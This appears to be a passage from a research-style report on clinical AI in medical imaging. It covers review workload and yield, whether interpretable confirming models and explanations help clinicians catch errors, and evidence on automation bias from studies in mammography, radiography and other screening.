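| Length of review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
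| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |

Reviewers could often dismiss a case quickly because they had the woman's earlier mammograms. In 54% of the dismissed cases, the suspicious area had not changed noticeably since the last screen. In another 30%, it looked benign.

Even if every timed review had taken the longest time in its row, the reviews would have lasted about 18 hours in total, or 36–54 hours of staff time with two or three readers present. At an hour each, the 55 recalls would have taken at least as long.

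The savings are estimates from simulations that used the same women's results. In one workflow, the software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader, whether to recall the woman or to clear her. This cut readings by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading had found. In another, the software replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both cleared the woman. This cut readings by 37%, missed none of the cancers found by routine reading, and lowered the recall rate by 12.2%.

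The researchers' main workflow combined the second of these simulations with the live extra review. It would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with almost the same number of recalls. The workload saving fell from 31% with one reviewer for each extra case to 25% with two and 19% with three.

These percentages measure the reduction in readings, not in reading time, and the simulations assume that readers would perform just as well with a different workload. The simulations also exclude the 10% of examinations that the software could not process. If two people still read those examinations, the 37% saving would fall to about 33% and the 44% saving to about 39%.

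### What can a three-second review find?

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested software as a check on radiologists' finished reports at two Dutch hospitals. One algorithm looked for abnormalities in each X-ray, and another extracted the findings from the radiologist's report. The system flagged a case if the first algorithm found something potentially important that the report did not mention.

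It flagged 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays (21.1%). A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed all the flagged X-rays in under five hours, about three seconds each on average. The radiologist judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant missed finding. Radiologists at the hospitals confirmed 35 of the 47: 25 lung nodules, 6 collapsed lungs and 4 areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces.

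The review yield, or the share of reviews that lead to a finding that matters, was therefore 0.9% by the first radiologist's judgment and 0.7% after confirmation, which is one confirmed finding per 151 reviews. Because the reviews were fast, each confirmed finding took about eight minutes of the first radiologist's time. A low yield is manageable if the reviewer can dismiss false alarms quickly.

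An average review of three seconds is long enough to see that the software has marked a rib or an old scar, or that the report describes the abnormality in other words. In a sample of 529 flagged cases, 94 reports used general phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to a specific finding. The reviewer probably had too little time to search for a faint nodule behind the heart or to compare the X-ray with earlier ones, which were not available. Some difficult cases took longer than the average to review.

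Nobody re-examined the 5,242 cases the reviewer dismissed, so the number of real findings the fast review missed is unknown. Radiologists could estimate it by rereading a random sample more slowly, but the sample would have to be large. If they reread 500 of the dismissed cases and found nothing, the fast review could still have missed findings in as many as 0.6% of all the dismissed cases. That would be about 31 missed findings, nearly as many as the 35 the review caught.

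GEMINI gives some reason to worry about very fast review, because 8 of its 11 cancers came from reviews that took more than 30 seconds. The German radiologists who reconsidered their decisions after an alert spent a median of 99 seconds on the examination. Reading mammograms and reading chest X-rays are different tasks, so these times are only a rough guide.

### When nearly every scan counts as a disagreement

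*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared software with radiologists' reports on 650 scans at an American hospital and found at least one discrepancy in 546 (84%). A senior chest radiologist reviewed the discrepant cases and agreed with the original report in all but two. The yield was at most 0.4%, lower than in the Dutch study, although discrepancies were four times as common.

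The count is high mainly because a scan counted as a disagreement unless the software and the report matched on the presence, number, size and location of nodules. In 206 scans, none of the discrepancies would have affected the patient's care. The other 340 involved what the researchers called actionable nodules, generally those of at least 6 mm. Even that group may be too broad, because the paper's examples include nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm.

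Only 180 scans had a disagreement about whether an actionable nodule was present. Reviewing just those would have cut the work by two thirds, but a large error in a nodule's size can also change a patient's treatment.

The adjudicator almost always sided with the reports, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the adjudicator knew which result came from the software and which from a colleague. The radiologists who wrote the reports had also seen the software's output, so they could already have corrected any errors it made obvious. A disagreement between two models would reach a clinician before anyone had had that chance, so reviewing it could find more errors.

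A narrower definition of disagreement can give a very different result. Topff and colleagues cite a study of a tool that checked emergency CT scans only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended the reports of 34 (68%). That is 1.8 corrections per 1,000 scans, compared with 1.4 per 1,000 X-rays in the Dutch study. The tool required about a hundredth as many reviews, although nodules are also easier to see on CT.

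### Eye and mouth screening

Baek and colleagues simulated double reading of retinal photographs with software replacing one of the two human readers. One specialist still read every photograph, and another settled disagreements. The average number of human readings per photograph was therefore 1 plus the disagreement rate, compared with 2 plus the disagreement rate for two human readers. The software reduced human readings per photograph from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11, a cut of 46–49%. This workflow can't save much more than half of the readings because a specialist still reads every photograph.

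Arbitration adds little to these totals because each arbitration counts as a single reading. Even for blocked retinal veins, where the software raised hundreds of false alarms, it added only 0.07 readings per photograph. The researchers did not record reading times, so the saving in specialists' hours is unknown.

*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test of a phone-based system in eastern Taiwan. Trained non-specialists photographed the mouths of 602 people, and the software marked lesions green, yellow or red. Red meant the person should see a specialist. Three specialists then reviewed all 4,283 usable photographs with the software's marks visible, so the system saved no specialist work in this study. The researchers did not measure workload.

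The software marked 68 lesions red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them (17.6%) as high-risk. They also found 4 high-risk lesions that the software had not marked red. It had marked one yellow and one green, and had not detected the other two. If the specialists had reviewed only the red marks, they would have had very little work but missed a quarter of the high-risk lesions. Reviewing the 345 yellow marks as well would have recovered only one of the four.

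Some of those reviews would have taken more than one specialist. Judging from the published counts, the three specialists initially disagreed about 46 of the 68 red lesions and had to meet to settle them. Only 2 of the 46 turned out to be high-risk.

### Why the figures differ so much

The table compares the yields. The first three rows compare software with people, and the last covers every lesion the software marked red. None of these studies tested disagreement between two models.

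| Study | Cases sent for review | Review found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues, chest CT | 546 of 650 scans (84%) | 2 reports to correct | 0.4% |
| Topff and colleagues, chest X-ray | 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays (21%) | 35 missed findings | 0.7% |
| de Vries and colleagues, live mammography | 1,345 of 10,889 women (12%) | 11 cancers | 0.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, mouth photographs | 68 lesions in 4,283 photographs | 12 high-risk lesions | 17.6% |

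Prevalence has a large effect on yield but often little effect on the number of reviews. In the serial worked example, 1% of people have the disease, and 15 of the 1,836 disagreements involve people who have it. At 5% prevalence, 73 of 1,821 disagreements would, so the clinician would find about five times as many patients for almost the same amount of work. Disease was also rare in the Taiwanese study, but the yield was still fairly high because the software raised only 13 false red marks per 1,000 photographs.

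The number of those false alarms depends on the threshold. In GEMINI, a stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases for extra review instead of 1,345 and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reviews found the remaining cancer. For macular degeneration, Baek and colleagues raised the software's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5%. The share of photographs needing a second human reading rose from 4–7% to 10–17%, and with one set of readers, the workflow's sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 94.0%.

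A threshold that suits one year's images may also create too much work later. When Kelly and colleagues ran their software in the background at two London services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the threshold using images from about eight years earlier. After two weeks they made it stricter, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A clinic that plans its reviewers' hours from old data could be badly short of staff in the first weeks.

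The saving also depends on what the new workflow is compared with. The simulation in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* used 6,904 retinal photographs, apparently the same ones Baek and colleagues used, but cut readings by 85–92%, compared with 46–49% in their study. In the simulated workflow, nobody reads the photographs that the software classifies as negative, and the comparison is with a single specialist reading every photograph.

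Where one person normally reads each image, reviewing disagreements can only add work. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* covers 93,319 X-rays from local health facilities in Yichang, China. Radiologists had found 70 of the 273 patients with tuberculosis, and software flagged 229, including all 70. The radiologists' and software's results differed on 12,918 X-rays, 159 of which belonged to patients with tuberculosis whom the radiologists had missed. Having a second person review every disagreement would increase the number of readings by 14%, and at most 1.2% of those extra readings would find a missed case.

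If radiologists instead read only the 13,515 X-rays that the software flagged, readings would fall by 85.5%. They would find between 70 and 229 of the patients, depending on how often they accepted the software's result.

How much work a two-model design appears to save also depends on the comparison. The 1,836 reviews in the serial example are 91% fewer than the readings needed for two people to read all 10,000 cases, and 82% fewer than for one person. The 12% saving given earlier is relative to a clinician reviewing everyone the screening model flagged, which isolates the confirming model's contribution. By that measure, the parallel design, with 2,472 reviews, adds 19% to the work.

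## Does an interpretable output help the reviewer find the model's mistakes?

The case for an interpretable confirming model assumes that clinicians will settle disagreements between the two models better if they can see the confirming model's reasons than if they see only the two labels. No study found so far tests this directly. The studies below gave clinicians an AI result with or without an explanation, so any disagreement was between a clinician and a model rather than between two models.

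An explanation could affect how much clinicians trust the model, how often they are right when the model is right, and how often they notice when it is wrong. Noticing errors matters most in a two-model design, because one of the models is wrong in every disagreement. In the serial worked example, a reviewer who always accepted the confirming model's reasons would be right in 99% of disagreements and still miss every patient with the disease among them.

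Average accuracy can hide the harm caused by incorrect AI results. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians' accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% after they saw a correct AI result but fell from 38.6% to 29.9% after they saw an incorrect one.

### The retinopathy reader study

The closest test used the retinopathy model of Djoumessi and colleagues, which scores small squares of a photograph and averages the scores. To keep the map of scores readable, the researchers trained the model to minimise this total:

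classification error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all the scores)

The second term penalises the model for scoring many squares far from zero. A larger λ gives a sparser map but can reduce accuracy, so the researchers chose a value that lowered accuracy only slightly.

Three ophthalmologists then marked the lesions on 65 photographs of mild or moderate retinopathy. As noted earlier, 96% of the highlighted regions in these photographs contained a lesion, but the figure was only 78% for mild disease. For boxes drawn from a post hoc explanation of a standard network, it was about 66% overall.

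The researchers did not measure how many lesions the model failed to highlight, which matters more in a serial design. In that design, the confirming model is negative in every disagreement, so the clinician may see few or no highlighted regions and must judge whether the model missed something.

In the reader study, six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience decided whether photographs showed any retinopathy. Three of the six had co-written the paper. They first worked alone, then saw the model's result and confidence, and then also saw up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring regions. Each task used 60 photographs, split equally among healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers selected the photographs so that the model was wrong on a quarter of them.

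| | Alone | With the AI result | With the result and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the result itself. The boxes may have helped with mild disease, but their advantage over the result alone could be due to chance. They had a clearer effect on speed, saving about four seconds per photograph, although practice may explain part of this if the readers did the tasks in that order.

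On the photographs the model got wrong, neither its result nor the boxes detectably changed the readers' accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the model's errors did not harm the readers' decisions, but with only 15 such photographs per task, or 90 decisions, the study could easily have missed a change of 10 percentage points in either direction. The readers also decided faster with the boxes on these photographs, so there is no sign that the boxes made them more suspicious.

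For photographs the model got right, the paper reports a highly significant gain in accuracy from adding the boxes. This is hard to reconcile with the overall results, which imply only about 10 more correct decisions out of 270.

The model's false alarms suggest why boxes might not expose an error. Two clinicians examined 30 photographs that the model had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities associated with retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, but too few for a diagnosis. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the abnormalities were real and still be misled about whether the patient had the disease.

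### Models that were biased on purpose

A 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested error detection more directly. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

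The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps could highlight signs of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, but the smaller drop with heatmaps could be due to chance.

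To catch the age bias, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone and then work out that the model was using bone density as a clue to age. A rule list would contain the rule "aged 80 or older: pneumonia likely", which a doctor could object to at once. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against heatmaps than against rules or points scores, which it did not test.

Later evidence on heatmaps is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made the radiologists less likely to rely on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty method of generating them did not cause the failure.

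The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites one study with a contrary result, in which clinicians given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review reports the two as a single measure, which could have improved mainly because clinicians accepted more of the correct recommendations.

### Tests of prototypes and named findings

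*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age by eye, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the matching prototypes as an explanation.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second improvement could be due to chance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

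The researchers also measured how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately. They counted a decision as appropriate if the clinician moved towards a model estimate that was more accurate than their own first guess, or did not move towards a less accurate one. Suppose a clinician guesses 24 weeks, the model estimates 28 and the true age is 27. Moving to 26 is appropriate, but it would be over-reliance if the true age were 23. Decisions were appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again no clear difference.

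Individual clinicians differed widely from these averages. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four less accurate. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Trust did not rise significantly, and one participant lost interest in the model's predictions altogether.

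The task was unusual, because sonographers normally measure a fetus rather than judge its age by eye. They might make better use of prototypes in a task they know well. But the clinic could not assume that all its reviewers would respond to an explanation the same way.

Explanations based on named findings look more promising, though most of the evidence comes from small studies. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately when they used these explanations. In a separate study, ten radiologists got no such benefit from heatmaps on a similar task. In a larger evaluation at six hospitals, 46 clinicians found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three quarters of obstetric ultrasound cases. None of these results shows whether clinicians noticed more of the model's errors.

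In a study with six clinicians, scores for named findings and comparisons with prototypes made the clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, whether those predictions were right or wrong.

### How radiographers responded to heatmaps

*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 12 British radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. Each examined 18 sets of arm, hand or shoulder X-rays. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's heatmap, and then its yes-or-no answer on whether anything was abnormal.

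The AI's answer matched the radiographers' majority view on 26 of the study's 30 sets, but its heatmaps matched their judgments much less well. When a radiographer had found an abnormality, the heatmap matched its location fully in 22% of cases, partly in 32% and not at all in 46%.

A reviewer who treated an odd-looking heatmap as a sign of error would therefore have rejected many answers that the radiographers considered correct. Poor heatmaps may also undermine trust in a model that is usually right. Trust was more strongly associated with agreeing with the heatmap than with agreeing with the yes-or-no answer.

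The radiographers said the AI's output would change their diagnosis in only 2 of 216 responses, and that it might in another 35. Trust was unrelated to these answers. However, the radiographers only reported what they would do. They also all saw the heatmap before the AI's yes-or-no answer, so the study could not cleanly separate the effects of the two.

The study also could not measure error detection, because the researchers used the radiographers' majority view as the correct diagnosis. If most of the radiographers missed a fracture and the AI found it, the study would have counted the AI as wrong.

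### Wrong results with convincing reasons

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether past COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Each prediction came with an explanation from an inherently interpretable Bayesian network, which links facts about the patient through probabilities, and two post hoc explanations of a black-box model.

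Each clinician saw five correct and five incorrect predictions and agreed, on average, with 86% of them. Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones. A prediction counted as incorrect if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused the high agreement.

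The clinicians preferred SHAP for its simplicity. SHAP is a post hoc method that ranks the facts about a patient by how strongly each pushed the prediction up or down. A clinic that chose its confirming model based on clinicians' preferences could therefore end up with an explanation of the screening model instead of a second opinion.

An explanation can be medically sensible even when the result is wrong. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that classified a low-risk patient as being at high risk of a heart attack, with 97% confidence. The explanation listed an age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a past stroke, which clinicians and regulators accepted as valid reasons for concern. Reading it would not have revealed the mistake, which lay in how much weight the network gave these risk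 factors.

Clinicians can still make errors with the explanations they rate highly. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses. Across all eight, half the participants trusted wrong AI diagnoses. Participants rated a box around the abnormality combined with a written report highest, but with this format 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

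### Which outcomes did the studies measure?

Researchers have measured trust much more often than error detection. Chen, Gomez and colleagues reviewed 68 articles in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (2022) and concluded that developers barely considered the people who would use their models. Clinicians have since taken part in more studies, but often only to give opinions. For example, in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated a breast-imaging model's prototypes and how much they trusted its classifications.

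Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that measured decision-making. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's errors. Two of these reported positive results, two reported negative results, one reported mixed results and one found no effect.

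The typical study had only ten clinicians, and larger studies often had less favourable results. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap could be due to chance, and 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong. In another, 45 emergency physicians used AI with heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

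Some studies, by design, cannot test whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so any increase in clinicians' willingness to follow it counted as an improvement.

The table shows what the main studies measured.

| Study | Trust | Accuracy when the model was right | Detection of errors |
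|---|---|---|---|
| Djoumessi and colleagues | No, only readers' confidence in their own decisions | Yes, improved | Yes, no clear effect |
| Jabbour's experiment | Not reported | Partly, through cases with an ordinary model | Yes, heatmaps gave no clear protection |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Yes, no clear change | Not separately | Partly, through reliance on worse estimates |
| Rainey and colleagues | Yes, higher when clinicians agreed with the AI | No | No |
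| Bergomi and colleagues | No, only ratings of the explanations | Not separately | Partly, through agreement with wrong predictions |
| Alattal and colleagues, pilot with 8 clinicians | Yes, improved | Not separately | Hardly, since only 2 of 10 results were wrong |
| Wagner and Schlippe | Yes, including trust in wrong diagnoses | Partly, without a clear comparison | Yes, half the participants trusted wrong diagnoses |

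### Reasons for only one of the two answers

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the two positive results on error detection came from designs that made clinicians compare alternatives. One design showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians reasons for and against a diagnosis. They diagnosed more accurately than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability.

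When two models disagree, only the confirming model can give readable reasons, so the disagreement doesn't offer the same kind of comparison. In a serial design, these are always reasons to clear the patient, so they could strengthen any existing distrust of the black-box model's positive results.

The clinic could reduce this imbalance by showing the regions that came closest to counting as disease, even when the confirming model's result is negative. This would give the clinician specific places to check for a missed lesion. The retinopathy model scores every square, so it wouldn't need another explanation method to do this. The clinic could also show similar past cases with confirmed diagnoses, some with the disease and some without.

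Researchers could test these displays by giving some clinicians only the two models' labels and others the labels plus the confirming model's reasons. They would need to count separately the diseased patients that clinicians recognised and the healthy people they cleared. To detect an increase from 60% to 75% in the share of diseased patients recognised, they would need about 150 readings of such patients in each group, and more if the same clinicians read many cases. Because so few disagreements involve a diseased patient, they would have to collect these cases from a very large programme or have several clinicians read each one.

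## Does a second model reduce automation bias?

Explanations have done little to stop clinicians from following a model's mistakes. A second model might do more, because it can contradict the first.

A second model could reduce automation bias, because a reviewer who sees two models disagree knows that at least one is wrong and may look harder at the image. It could also increase the bias if reviewers stop looking when the models agree, which would make a shared error even harder to catch than one model's mistake.

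Agreement does justify some extra trust. In the serial worked example, 4.7% of the people the screening model flags have the disease, compared with 34% of those both models flag. But if the models share false alarms, with the covariance of 0.03 used earlier, the 34% falls to 15%. A doctor who knows only that two models agreed can't tell whether 34% or 15% applies.

In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists had only one source of advice, so the experiment could not show whether a second would have made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

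### Second opinions on film reviews

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested the effect of a second opinion in three randomised experiments. Crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each worker saw the same 20 reviews with an AI model's answers, 15 of which were right.

The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people followed, and under-reliance, the share of its right answers that they rejected.

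In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw another crowd worker's judgment on every review. The researchers had collected these judgments beforehand from people who had not seen the AI's answers. From these people, the researchers formed three groups of advisers, who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and none significantly changed accuracy. With the advisers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The AI was right on 15 of every 20 reviews, so people made about 0.6 more correct decisions on the 5 it got wrong and about 0.9 fewer on the 15 it got right. If the two effects stayed the same size, the second opinion would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right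 less than about 66% of the time.

Participants also took longer to decide when the second opinion came from advisers who often disagreed with the AI. So disagreement may have made them reconsider, but it did not clearly make them better at telling which answer was right.

The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the stated source of a second opinion matters. Some participants were told that it came from another crowd worker, and others that it came from a second AI model trained with a different algorithm. All the second opinions were actually human judgments from the first experiment. The stated source made no detectable difference to reliance or accuracy.

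Second opinions did more harm this time. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that received them, and over-reliance fell in three. Accuracy fell significantly in two groups, one with a supposed AI adviser that usually agreed with the first model and one with a human adviser that usually disagreed.

### Did agreement make people trust the AI more?

Lu and colleagues also analyzed individual reviews. The table shows the chance that a typical participant would follow the AI on a typical review, calculated from their statistical model for the first experiment. It covers the advisers who agreed with the AI most often.

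| | No second opinion | Second opinion agreed | Second opinion disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| AI was wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |

Agreement from a second opinion did not make people more likely to follow the AI. When both made the same mistake, people followed the AI less often than those who had no second opinion. The second experiment showed a similar pattern. The analysis was exploratory, but it is evidence against the prediction that agreement creates false confidence.

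Disagreement reduced trust almost as much when the AI was right (20 percentage points) as when it was wrong (24 points). Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the amount of disagreement to judge how good the AI was overall, and then trusted it less on every review. That could also explain why they followed the AI less even when the second opinion agreed with it.

A clinician who reviews only disagreements would see the confirming model contradict the screening model every time. In the serial worked example, the screening model would be wrong in nearly all of these cases, so the clinician could easily learn to dismiss it. Over-reliance on the screening model is therefore probably a smaller danger in that design than dismissing it when it is right.

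### How far the film-review results apply to clinics

The second opinions were poor. Based on the published agreement rates, the advisers who agreed with the AI most often were right on about 72% of the reviews, compared with 75% for the AI. The middle group was right on about 52%, and the group that agreed least often on 42%, which is worse than guessing. A more accurate confirming model might help people more, especially if they knew how accurate it was.

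The participants also seem to have read very little. The 20 reviews contained at least 5,600 words, yet the median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would require more than 30 words a second, even with no time spent on the instructions and final survey. Many participants must have skimmed the reviews or relied on the answers on the screen. Clinicians know more about their task and have more reason to care about the result, so they may use a second opinion differently. But fast review is also common in clinics, as the three-second checks of chest X-rays showed.

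### Physicians with a learned model and a standard risk scale

In the medical study closest to the two-model design, *Three-stage intelligent support of clinical decision making* (2020), Kovalchuk, Kopanitsa and colleagues showed 19 physicians in Saint Petersburg the records of past patients. The learned model, which combined many decision trees, used age, weight, body mass index, body surface area and two blood-pressure readings to estimate the risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years.

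For some cases, the physicians saw only this model's estimate. For others, they also saw the result of FINDRISK, a standard questionnaire that estimates diabetes risk from eight facts about the patient. For the rest, they saw both results and a SHAP explanation of the learned model. The researchers assigned one of these three versions at random for each case, and each physician reviewed about 30 cases. The physicians rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

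| What the physicians saw | Agreed with the model | Understood the information | Would use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model only | 4.11 | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Learned model and FINDRISK | 3.75 | 4.16 | 3.87 |
| Both, with an explanation | 3.90 | 4.20 | 3.87 |

The researchers had expected the opposite order, with the fullest version rated highest. After discussing the result with the physicians, they concluded that the familiar scale had made the physicians more critical of the model. One physician said the scale helped show when the model had put too much weight on a factor that mattered little for a particular patient. This fits the prediction that a second result makes people think again, but the researchers came up with this explanation only after seeing the ratings.

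More criticism of the model is useful only if physicians are criticizing its mistakes. Kovalchuk and colleagues did not test whether they were, or compare the accuracy of the physicians' decisions across the three versions. They report that physicians disagreed with the model in 13% of all cases, and that the patients' later records supported the model in 66% of those disagreements. If FINDRISK led physicians to disagree more often when the model was right, it may have made their judgments worse.

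The two tools also estimate risk over different periods, ten years for FINDRISK and five for the learned model, so a patient could have a 35% risk on FINDRISK and a 20% risk on the learned model without either being wrong. The researchers did not report ratings separately for cases where the two conflicted, so the different time frames may partly explain the lower agreement.

Some of the physicians' doubts about the learned model were probably reasonable. It classified 88% of patients correctly in its training data but only 70% in the test data. About 10% of the patients later developed diabetes. At that rate, and with the sensitivity and specificity reported in the paper, fewer than one in five patients the model classified as high-risk would develop the disease.

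Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 570 answers, but the counts for the three versions add up to 542. It also attributes the same sensitivity and specificity to FINDRISK in one place and to the learned model in another. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they seem to be calculated as if every rating were independent, although each physician gave many. Only three of the 19 physicians were endocrinologists, the specialists who treat diabetes.

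The study therefore gives a reason to test a readable score alongside a black-box model, with physicians making real decisions. Researchers could record, for each case, whether the two results conflict and whether the physician's final decision matches the correct one.

### Telling radiologists that the first reader was AI

The French study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* comes closer to clinical reading, although it tested how people responded to one earlier reader rather than to two models. Four radiologists were second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each case came with marks from either commercial software or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. The second readers were told whether the marks came from AI or a person in half the cases, but not in the rest, where both kinds of marks looked the same.

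Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a human, and in 13.6% when they did not. Both percentages are out of all cases, including those in which the first reader made no mistake. According to the paper's abstract, the figures cover only AI first readers, but according to its results section, they cover both AI and human ones. If the results section is correct, knowing the source of the first reading may have made radiologists more careful in general instead of more suspicious of AI.

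In a separate analysis comparing first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was AI. Automation bias would be expected to lower them. The radiologists had received a summary of the software's accuracy and common mistakes beforehand, which may have helped.

Across AI and human first readers combined, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers, counting each breast separately. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, seven when they knew the marks came from AI and six when the source was hidden. Hiding the source therefore did not clearly reduce such dismissals.

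Despite the extra scrutiny, the final decision was right less often when AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the software raised more false alarms than the second readers could remove. The radiologists may have been more alert than usual because they had no earlier mammograms to compare and far more of the women had cancer than in ordinary screening.

### When following the AI helps

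Automation bias does not always make decisions worse overall. If the AI is more accurate than the person, following it more often can improve their results, even though they will sometimes change a correct decision to a wrong one.

Researchers in Victoria, Australia, simulated automation bias using records of 149,105 breast-screening examinations. They did this by changing the human readers' decisions to match the AI's in up to half of the cases where the two disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. The AI had a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 96.0%, compared with averages of 66.3% and 95.6% for individual radiologists. The standard process, with two radiologists and an arbitrator, reached 79.8% and 96.0%.

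Switching to the AI's opinion more often improved the performance of a radiologist working alone, bringing it closer to the AI's. But when the AI replaced one of two first readers, switching by the arbitrator did harm. Without switching, that workflow had a sensitivity of 82.3%, higher than the standard process. As the arbitrator switched more often, the result depended increasingly on the AI alone, and sensitivity fell towards 75.0%. It was lower than in the standard process once the arbitrator switched in roughly 30% or more of the disagreements.

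The effect varied among designs with several readers. When the AI only decided whether an examination needed one reader or two, following it more often changed the results little. The researchers chose the amount of switching, so the simulation shows what effect automation bias would have at each level, but not how common it is.

In a two-model design, a reviewer can also be biased towards either model, and the results differ greatly depending on which one. Suppose that when the models disagree, the clinician in the serial worked example recognises 80% of the diseased patients and correctly clears 95% of the healthy people. The table shows what happens if the clinician instead accepts one model's answer without thinking in 30% of the disagreements. It assumes that the models' errors are independent.

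| Reviewer's behaviour | Diseased patients found, out of 100 | Healthy people referred after review |
|---|---|---|
| No bias towards either model | 94 | 91 |
| Accepts the confirming model's negative result in 30% of disagreements | 91 | 64 |
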